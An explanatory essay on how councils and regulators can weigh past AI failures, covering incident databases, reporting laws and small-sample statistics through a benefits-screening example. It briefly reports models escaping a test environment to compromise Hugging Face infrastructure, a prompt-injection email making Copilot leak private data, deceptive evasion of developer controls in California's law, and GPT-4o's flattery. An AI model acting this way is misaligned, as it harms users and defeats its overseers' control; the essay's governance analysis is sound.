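# Using past AI deployment failures as evidence in governance decisions

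## What does it mean to use a past AI failure as evidence?

Public bodies and companies often have to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be used after a similar one has failed elsewhere. A city considering a model to screen benefit claims will know of other cities whose models picked out the wrong people. Opponents cite the earlier failure to argue for refusal. Supporters usually reply that circumstances have changed (the different-circumstances defence), or that the system or the people overseeing it have improved (an improvement claim). An earlier case used this way is a precedent. A precedent can bind a judge, but for a council or regulator it is only evidence, and someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

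The decision may be to approve a system for first use, expand it to more people or tasks, renew a contract or licence, or restart a system after a pause. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, faced a restart decision in 2026. It had stopped freeway driving in May after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). It returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in late July. By then it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated the software that recognises scenes and chooses routes, according to KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Both cases involved the same company and fleet, so the argument was mostly about whether the update worked. When a different supplier offers a different system to a different city, people must first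 decide whether the two cases are comparable at all.

The failures that people cite also vary. Some are harms in full deployment. Amnesty International reports that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. Other cases are failed pilots, which are limited trials run before a decision on wider use. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted a model that scored welfare applications on whether they deserved investigation. A member of staff then checked the result, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city shelved the project that November.

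Sources can disagree about whether a pilot failed. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who analysed the city's data found that investigations mostly went up, that the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating, and that it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam reports positive results on the chosen metrics and attributes the pilot's end to the city council's concerns. Anyone who cites Amsterdam as a precedent needs to say which measure the pilot failed on.

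The third kind is the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. "Incident" usually means an event in which an AI system caused harm, but sources differ on whether it also covers near misses. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) included cases where a system "very nearly caused" harm. Aviation draws the line differently, calling a small cockpit fire an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns crew members. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that such differences limit how far cases can be compared, which matters when they are used as precedent. A near miss is also awkward evidence because it can support both sides of an argument, as the cockpit fire shows both that a fire can start and that the crew could put it out.

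### Possibility, frequency and cause

A past failure may show that a kind of failure is possible, how often it happens, or what causes it. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating proof of one as proof of another.

Possibility is the easiest thing to establish, since one well-documented case is enough. McGregor describes a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking after a recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer building a self-driving car can learn from this that printed faces may confuse image recognition, and can add such images to the safety tests without knowing how many buses carry faces. However, a lack of known cases does not show that a harm is impossible. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, call the stage before any known case of a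 harm "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warn that it may reflect poor detection and reporting. Possibility alone usually justifies a test or a safeguard, but rarely justifies rejecting a system unless the harm would be very grave, because almost any useful system can fail in some way.

Estimating how often AI systems cause harm requires knowing how much people use them. Abraham and colleagues note that the number of reported incidents can rise because systems cause harm more often per use, because more people use them, or because more people report what happens. A count alone cannot distinguish these causes. Self-driving cars in California are a rare case with data on both incidents and use, since state law requires companies testing them to report collisions and the state also has figures for miles driven. Medicine has the same difficulty with counts. The US Food and Drug Administration collects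 reports of side effects, but the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that they cannot be used to estimate how often side effects occur. Many drugs appear often in the reports simply because many people take them.

An error rate is easier to calculate for a pilot, because whoever ran it knows how many cases it processed, but there is still more than one rate to choose from. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the first version of the Amsterdam model wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants and 25.9 percent of the Dutch applicants who had given no cause for investigation. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6 percent were flagged wrongly. All three figures describe the same errors, but a critic and a supporter could each quote a correct one and seem to be talking about different systems.

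Cause is the hardest to establish and often the most useful, because whether a failure is likely to carry over to another system depends on the causal pathway, the chain of steps that led to it. Incident reports often leave this out. An FDA report, for example, may list several drugs and several reactions without linking any one drug to any one reaction. Companies usually know more about the causes of their own failures, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that they are reluctant to write them down because a plaintiff could obtain a written account of harm.

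Amsterdam was open about its data, but its model's failure can still be only partly explained. The designers trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports connects this mismatch with a flagging threshold that was too low, which would explain the excess of flags and which the city could have corrected by raising the threshold. The model's bias is harder to explain. The first version was biased against applicants without Dutch citizenship. After the city reweighted the training data, this bias largely vanished in testing, but in the pilot the model was biased against Dutch applicants instead. Another city could check its own training data for a similar mismatch, but it can learn from the reversed bias only that a correction that works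 in testing may not hold in use.

In debate, people often treat evidence for one of the three claims as evidence for another. A critic might describe one terrible case, which shows that such a failure is possible, and then argue as though it were common. A supporter might show that engineers have removed one known cause and then argue as though the failure rate were now zero.

### The two errors and who pays for them

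An institution can dismiss a precedent that applies and deploy a system that fails as its predecessor did, or it can follow a precedent that does not apply and reject a system that would have worked. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls the corresponding regulatory mistakes green-lighting and red-lighting. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, had already built a theory of organisational reliability around both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle.

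In Kaivanto's model, the choice depends on the ratio between the expected costs of a mistaken refusal and a mistaken approval. Refusal is the better policy if a mistaken refusal would cost much less than a mistaken approval, and approval is better if it would cost much more. In between, it is best to wait and monitor. If people do not trust the evidence to separate safe systems from dangerous ones at all, the middle option disappears and the cost ratio alone determines the choice, so each interest group follows its own view of the costs. A precedent is therefore useful to the extent that it helps distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, which it does not do if both sides can interpret it as they please.

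In *Risk and Rationality*, a philosophical study of how societies judge technological hazards, Shrader-Frechette (1991) gave an influential account of who bears the risk when those judgments are wrong. Rejecting a safe technology is mainly a risk to industry, which loses money, while accepting an unsafe one is a risk to the public, which may lose health or life. She argued that under uncertainty institutions should normally guard against the public risk first, because protection from harm is more basic than the provision of benefits, the public has less information and less money with which to protect itself, and producers receive most of the gains. She rejected the comparison with criminal trials, where acquitting the guilty is considered better than convicting the innocent. Criminal law favors the accused because the accused is the vulnerable party, but with a hazardous technology the public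 is the vulnerable party.

Shrader-Frechette's argument applies only partly to benefits screening. Claimants do suffer when officials dismiss a precedent that applies. In Amsterdam, an investigator could ask for a flagged person's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home. But claimants can also suffer when officials accept a precedent that doesn't apply. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Amsterdam aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. The existing process also did harm, since Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. Shrader-Frechette meant her rule as a presumption that could be rebutted case by case, and it still seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy. But a new system's errors should be compared with those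 staff already make, which many arguments from precedent leave out.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) offers some evidence on how common needless caution is. For that report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulation against risks that turned out not to exist. They accepted only four: the 1976 swine flu response in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. Most of the rest were real risks, open questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where one risk was traded for another. The harm in the four accepted cases was mainly economic, although the swine flu measures also led to some deaths. A commentary from the Cambridge Network objects that the definition was too narrow, since a case counted only if regulators had acted and there was high confidence that the risk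 was low.

That objection has some force, and research on learning strengthens it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a "hot stove effect", in which people and organisations that repeat what worked and drop what went badly become biased against options that merely started badly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, explains that people who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop and never collect the results that would correct them. Similarly, a city that wrongly deploys a model will hear from the people it harms, but one that wrongly refuses a model may never learn that it was wrong. So four in 88 is probably a poor guide to how often institutions follow precedents that do not apply. However, Denrell and March also found that protections against dropping good options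 too early make an organisation more likely to persist with bad ones.

### Overfitting to precedent

Overfitting to precedent means drawing a rule from accidental features of a few past failures, so that the rule misjudges new cases. The idea comes from statistics, where a model overfits when it matches accidental patterns in the data it learned from and then predicts new cases badly.

Suppose three cities have each withdrawn a benefits-screening model bought from an outside contractor. All three models flagged too many people because they were trained on old investigation files, in which suspicious cases were far more common than among ordinary applicants. A fourth city reviews these failures and decides never to buy such a model from a contractor. The rule fits all three cases, but it blocks a contractor's model trained on representative data and allows a model that the city's own staff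 trained on old investigation files. The past failures are evidence against the staff's model, which shares the flaw that caused them, but the city has used them to reject the contractor's.

Coincidences like this are easy to find in small sets of cases. Suppose an analyst records 20 yes-or-no features of each failure, all unrelated to its cause, independent of one another, and as likely to be present as absent. The chance that three cases agree on any given feature is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. On average, five of the 20 features will match across all three cases, and the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or over 99 percent. With ten cases, the average number of features that match across all of them drops to about 0.04. Real features don't fit these assumptions neatly, and common ones match more often. If most cities buy their software from contractors, most failed systems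 will have come from contractors, and so will most successful ones.

To judge whether a feature of a past failure matters, we can check whether systems that did not fail also had it and whether it played any part in causing the failure. But worry about overfitting can go too far, since any two cases differ in some way and a determined supporter of a new system can always find a difference. Hansen and Tickner saw few parallels among their four false alarms and concluded that each risk is unique and calls for a flexible approach. That is a sensible caution against crude rules, but someone who wanted to ignore every precedent could make the same argument.

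### The benefits-screening example

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties. A city pilots a model that screens benefit claims and flags some for investigation. The model wrongly flags claimants in 20 of 200 pilot cases, and the city withdraws it. Later, the city has a new version of the model and a new review panel to catch its mistakes. The panel changes the oversight structure, meaning the people, rules, monitors and powers meant to find and correct a system's errors. Together, the new model and panel have handled 20 trial cases without an error, and the council must decide whether to deploy them.

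Critics on the council correctly point out that one case in ten went wrong in the pilot. Supporters reply, also correctly, that the pilot tested a different model without a panel, and that the new arrangement has a clean record.

The council does not know why the 20 errors happened, so it cannot yet say whether the new version removes their cause. It also does not know whether the 20 trial cases were as difficult as the original 200. The model and the panel changed together, so if the clean trial reflects a real improvement, nobody can tell which change produced it. The council also has no figure for how often its caseworkers, who currently screen the claims, flag the wrong people.

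## What do the records of past AI failures contain, and what do they miss?

A council that cannot explain why its own pilot failed may look for similar failures elsewhere. Four public collections are the usual places to search, and all four rely heavily on news reports.

### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database (McGregor, 2021) is one of the largest collections of AI failure records. Anyone can submit a public report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. They group reports about the same event into one incident and record who built the system, who used it and whom it allegedly harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. A later copy of the database, used in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), held 1,365 incidents.

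The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that crawls the web for news reports of AI incidents and classifies them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from the public, much as the AI Incident Database does. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run an AI Incident Tracker, which sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. Because the collections overlap, an analyst who adds up their totals will count many failures more than once.

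A failure reaches one of these collections only if someone notices the harm and connects it to an AI system, and a journalist thinks it worth a story. For the AI Incident Database, someone must usually then submit the story. Richards and colleagues point out that the press favours surprising or controversial cases and covers some harmed groups better than others, and that almost all the database's reports are in English. Most contributors have submitted one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that this focus may reflect the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

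Failures in benefits screening are easy to miss because a claimant who gets a letter from an investigator may never learn that a model flagged the claim. Amsterdam's pilot is well known because the city was open about its data and journalists analysed it. If another city had dropped a similar model without announcing it, the collections would probably have no record of it. The collections can therefore make open institutions look worse than secretive ones.

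### Which events count as incidents

The collections also differ in what they accept. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm if they have become public. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares these definitions and concludes that policy bodies mostly require actual harm, while broader definitions also cover potential harm.

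Wei and Heim separate the stages more finely. They call a flaw in a system an "issue" and reserve "incident" for an event, either a near miss or a harm event. A screening model with a badly set threshold has an issue from the day its designers choose it. If the model wrongly flags a claimant but a caseworker notices before opening an investigation, that is a near miss. If the investigation goes ahead and harms the claimant, it is a harm event.

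Near misses are scarce in the records, even where the definition of an incident includes them, because a failure that hurt nobody rarely makes the news. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. This makes improvements in oversight much harder to judge. Data on how often caseworkers catch a model's mistakes would help show whether a review panel works, but records of harm mostly contain mistakes that nobody caught in time.

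### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since companies know about failures that never reach the press. The table lists the main reporting duties as of December 2026. "Frontier developers" are companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Start date was 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
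| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's *Article 73* covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are maximums, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk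 and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help anyone who later uses the incident as a precedent, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

For now, though, Article 73 may produce few reports. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, those obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Regulators probably could not enforce Article 73 against the supplier of a benefits-screening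 model before December 2027.

The American laws target much rarer events. Three of the four categories in California's definition require actual harm, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The fourth covers a model that materially raises the risk of catastrophe by using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. An earlier version of New York's law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators replaced it with California's definition.

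An incident in July 2026 showed how uncertain these boundaries are. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear whether the American laws required OpenAI to report the breach.

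A separate European code of practice for general-purpose models sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days for reporting serious harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. Such cases are near misses, so the law largely leaves them out, as the public collections do. The reports also go to authorities, so a city council cannot count on reading them.

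### What an investigator needs to establish a cause

News reports seldom contain enough detail to explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle. The vehicle braked unexpectedly before one accident and misidentified a stop sign before the other, but a coarse classification could list both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. An engineer who relied on that record would not know that the two accidents might need different repairs.

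Ezell and colleagues focus on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They trace failures to system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable breakdowns in the agent's work, such as overlooking or misinterpreting an input, without implying a human-like mind. One failure can involve all three, since a malicious web page does damage only if the agent acts on it and no filter stops it.

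An investigator needs activity logs to reconstruct the sequence of events. These should contain the standing instructions, the user's request, any outside material the agent received, its written reasoning, and its responses and actions, all with timestamps. The written reasoning can reveal a false assumption or an undesirable plan, although it does not always match the process that produced the answer. The investigator also needs logs from the software around the model, because a filter or connecting code may have failed while the model worked normally.

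The investigator also needs to know exactly which version of the system was running and its settings. Developers should keep change logs that list new training data and changes to the training methods and surrounding software. Without these, nobody can check whether a recent update introduced the fault. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access to the model so they can re-run the events. If the agent used tools, the investigator needs each tool's version, its permissions, the errors it returned and its state before and after the failure.

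The public record of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how much is usually missing. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, and Microsoft issued a fix. Public notices describe the attack but omit the details that would show how and why Copilot complied. To judge whether the fix was adequate, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. When a company says it has fixed a fault, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it removed the cause or only blocked one example of the fault.

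Even a developer with complete access to its own system may not be able to determine why it failed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

Developers also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. An institution that wants to learn from a past failure should therefore ask for the records early. For a benefits-screening model, the equivalent records would be the data on each claimant, the model version, the score, the flagging threshold, the caseworker's decision and the result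 of any investigation. The council could then check whether the model scored claimants badly, the city set the threshold too low, or caseworkers accepted flags they should have questioned.

Public investigations sometimes describe AI failures in detail, as regulators did in their reports on the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The researcher Carl Macrae used these reports and press coverage to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

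### What researchers have found in the records

The database contains little technical detail, so Richards and colleagues used it to study how people and companies respond to failures. They sorted all 962 incidents by developer, by the organisation using the system and by the groups harmed, then looked closely at 48 incidents for which editors had tagged an official response. Members of the public going about ordinary civic life were harmed in 39 percent of incidents, users in 35 percent and vulnerable people in 34 percent. Some incidents harmed more than one group. In almost 45 percent of incidents, the same organisation had built and deployed the system.

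Official explanations were very rare. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a direct and proactive acknowledgement from a developer or deployer. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. In the few official responses, companies promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently, so these responses are little help in testing a claim of improvement.

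The study also found that knowing the developer or deployer did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and the responses came from people demanding action. The strength of the public reaction to a past case is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone has explained it.

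Mumtaz and colleagues asked whether incident reports contained evidence of the monitoring and reporting that governance rules call for. They kept 1,123 of 1,365 records after a first screening for relevance and date (2020 to 2026). They then excluded categories such as malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480 records to analyse. A program searched the reports and their accompanying data for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework.

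The study found no evidence of the post-deployment monitoring required by the AI Act in 77.1 percent of the 480 incidents. Organisations found only 24 incidents, or 5 percent, through their own monitoring, while outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators found the other 456. Of the 24, 87.5 percent showed full or partial compliance with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the others.

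These results are weaker evidence of bad governance than they appear. Journalists may not mention a company's monitoring, and the AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems was not yet binding when most of these incidents happened. The comparison between internal and external detection is also partly circular, because the program used how an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies may resolve many failures internally before the public learns of them, which would inflate the share of recorded failures that outsiders found.

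Detection looks very different in data on operational faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Operational faults are not the same as the harms that reach the news, so the two figures measure different things. But they show that how well internal monitoring appears to work depends heavily on which data an analyst uses.

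### Patterns, rates and trends

The collections are most useful for showing which failures are possible and which keep recurring. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of which damaged emergency vehicles. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked fire truck in Indiana and a woman died. A regulator could reasonably respond by testing how such systems handle stationary emergency vehicles, but the records do not show that Teslas hit emergency vehicles more often than other cars do.

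A simple formula shows why a count of records cannot settle that question:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Collections of AI failures normally provide only the number of recorded incidents, which is consistent with many different harm rates. Suppose a collection contains 30 wrongful investigations linked to model A and 10 linked to model B. If journalists found 30 percent of the cases involving A and only 5 percent of those involving B, the true totals are 100 and 200. If A screened a million claims and B half a million, the rate of wrongful investigations was one per 10,000 claims for A and one per 2,500 for B. Model B would then be four times as dangerous per claim, despite having a third as many records.

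Aviation has better information about how complete its incident records are. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. The AI collections have no comparable estimate of the share of incidents they capture. They would need a separate estimate for each type of system, because a crash on a public road is much more likely to make the news than a wrongly flagged benefit claim.

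The number of incidents also depends on how editors count repeated failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unsolved problem, both when the same failure recurs and when one model harms many people. If editors count each Tesla crash as a separate incident, then to be consistent they might also have to count each family in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which would add tens of thousands of incidents. If they count the whole scandal as one incident, it looks as small as a single crash. Neither rule is wrong, but if an analyst compares car crashes with welfare failures by counting records, the result will depend mostly on which rule the editors used.

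Trends in incident counts have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database grew by 42 percent between the copy that Richards and colleagues used and the one that Mumtaz and colleagues used. Wider use of AI, closer press coverage or the addition of older cases could explain that growth, even if the risk per use fell.

A council can still search the collections for ways screening models have gone wrong and test its own model for each. To get an error rate, it will have to ask the cities that ran those models how many claims they screened, how many they wrongly flagged, and how they identified those mistakes.

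## How much can one failure, or a few, show?

The council in the benefits example counted 20 errors in 200 cases during its own pilot, and none in 20 cases during its trial of the new model and panel. The pilot is strong evidence that the first model erred often, but the trial is much weaker evidence that the new model and panel do better, even if the two sets of cases were equally difficult.

### What the two trials show

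The pilot's error rate was 10 percent, but another 200 claims would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians allow for this chance variation by calculating a 95 percent confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 20 errors in 200 cases, the interval runs from about 7 to 15 percent. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent would average two errors in 200 cases and would almost never make 20.

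If a system errs in a share p of cases, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 10 percent error rate and 20 cases, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. So if the new model and panel were no better than the old model, they would still pass the trial about one time in eight. The old model's true error rate is also uncertain. An unimproved system would pass 23 percent of the time if that rate was 7 percent, and 4 percent of the time if it was 15 percent.

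The 12 percent is the chance of a clean trial if nothing improved, so it does not follow that a clean trial means an 88 percent chance that the system has improved. That chance also depends on how likely an improvement was before the trial, and therefore on what the city changed.

The council should also ask how many trials there were. Suppose the supplier tested five versions, none of them better than the original, on 20 cases each. The chance that at least one version made no errors is nearly half. If the supplier then showed the council only that version, the record would look as good as that of a system that had passed its only trial.

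### The rule of three

A clean trial can also show how high the true error rate could be without making the result surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest error rate p that passes this test in a trial of n cases is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 cases, it is about 14 percent, which is higher than the error rate in the original pilot.

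A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the shortcut for samples of more than 30.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance that a system with a 10% error rate would pass |
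|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |

About 30 cases without an error would be enough to suggest that the new arrangement has an error rate below 10 percent. To claim a rate below 1 percent, the city would need about 300. If one error occurred, the city would need about 470 cases in total, with no second error, to make the same claim.

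Medical researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed patients who received an inhaled painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems regardless of the painkiller, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

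Critics can also misuse the upper bound by treating it as an estimate of the error rate. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three when a side effect is discovered only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Similarly, the 20 clean cases are too few to rule out a 14 percent error rate, but they do not show that the new system errs that often.

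How much a clean trial shows also depends on how carefully people looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. In benefits screening, some wrong flags come to light only when a claimant appeals months later. If the city notices only half of its errors, the true error rate could be as high as 28 percent even after 20 apparently clean cases, and the city would need about 600 such cases to claim a rate below 1 percent.

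The overall figure can also hide a problem in one group. If five of the 20 trial claimants were single parents, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to 45 percent for that group. Amsterdam's model treated some groups worse than others, so a city that knows of that pilot has reason to check each group separately. All these calculations also assume that errors are independent. If the 20 claims came from one neighbourhood and were handled by one caseworker in one week, the council may learn little more from them than from a few claims.

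Small samples are much better for showing that a system falls short of a demanding target. *Value of Small Sample Sizes in Rapid Cycle QI* gives the example of a hospital that aims to check patients' medication lists correctly 80 percent of the time. If auditors pull 20 charts and find 10 or fewer correct, they can be confident that the hospital is missing its target, because a hospital that met it would get a result that low only about three times in 1,000. If a supplier promises an error rate of 1 percent and the model makes two errors in its first 20 cases, the council has good reason to doubt the promise. A model with a 1 percent error rate would make two or more errors in 20 cases only 1.7 percent of the time.

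Even a large sample with no failures cannot show exactly how rare a very rare failure is. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) examines the chance that the next observation will be of a kind absent from the sample so far. It proves that no method can always estimate this chance to within a given percentage of its true value without further assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. A city with 300 error-free cases can say that its error rate is probably below 1 percent, but it cannot tell from those cases alone whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

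### Learning more from each event

Error counts leave out most of what an organisation can learn about a failure. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn from events too rare to count. They can experience an event more richly, by examining it in detail and considering several interpretations. They can also simulate experience, by studying near misses and working out what could have happened.

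*Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) describes a chemical plant fire that shows how much people can learn from a single failure. The plant investigated the fire instead of only repairing the heater where it broke out. Investigators found that maintenance staff had changed how they cleaned the heater's tubes without checking that the new method worked, and it had left a residue of coke inside. Operators had also turned up the burners to increase production, and had moved the hottest spots away from the instruments meant to detect danger. Nobody had asked what these changes would do together. The plant then began reviewing the wider effects of proposed changes, which could prevent failures in equipment unrelated to the heater.

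The council could study its 20 errors in the same way, tracing each one from the claimant's data to the caseworker's decision. If 16 of the 20 claimants had irregular wages, engineers would have a possible cause to test. They would also need to know how many of the 180 claimants without errors had irregular wages.

A detailed investigation can still reach the wrong answer. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that it may be hard to tell whether a condition that preceded an accident contributed to it or was a coincidence, and that disputes over liability can obscure the real causes. Managers may also not want the answer. At the nuclear plants Carroll studied, investigators wanted to know which defences had failed, while managers wanted recommendations that would fix the problem and restore control. Managers sometimes watered down or refused the recommendations because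 of the cost.

Near misses provide more events to study. American pilots can report them to a confidential system run by NASA, which gives them limited protection from penalties. After an accident, NASA's analysts search the database for near accidents in similar conditions. According to Tamuz, these reports showed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. But the warning did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, and nobody acted until the turbulence had caused several accidents.

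How an organisation defines a near miss affects what it learns. Tamuz describes a case in which two aircraft came dangerously close over La Guardia Airport, but air traffic controllers did not report it because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. She also found that automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts, while voluntary reports are better at revealing causes. A city could use both, with software recording every flag that the review panel overturns and caseworkers explaining what went wrong.

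Records of near misses would also show how much the city depends on its panel. Suppose the new model wrongly flags 50 claimants in 1,000 cases and the panel catches 48 of these errors. A count of harms would include only the two the panel missed, while a count that added the near misses would show that the model wrongly flags claimants in 5 percent of cases. Harm could therefore rise sharply if the panel became overworked.

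Simulation goes further from the recorded facts. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme that selects events that could have affected safety, analyses how severe each one was, and combines the results across plants. The city could run the 200 original pilot claims through its new model and see whether it still flags the 20 people whom the old one wrongly flagged. This would cost little and ensure that both models were tested on equally hard cases. However, if engineers had used those 200 claims to adjust the new model, it might do well on them and badly on new ones. The replay would also not show how the panel behaves with a full caseload.

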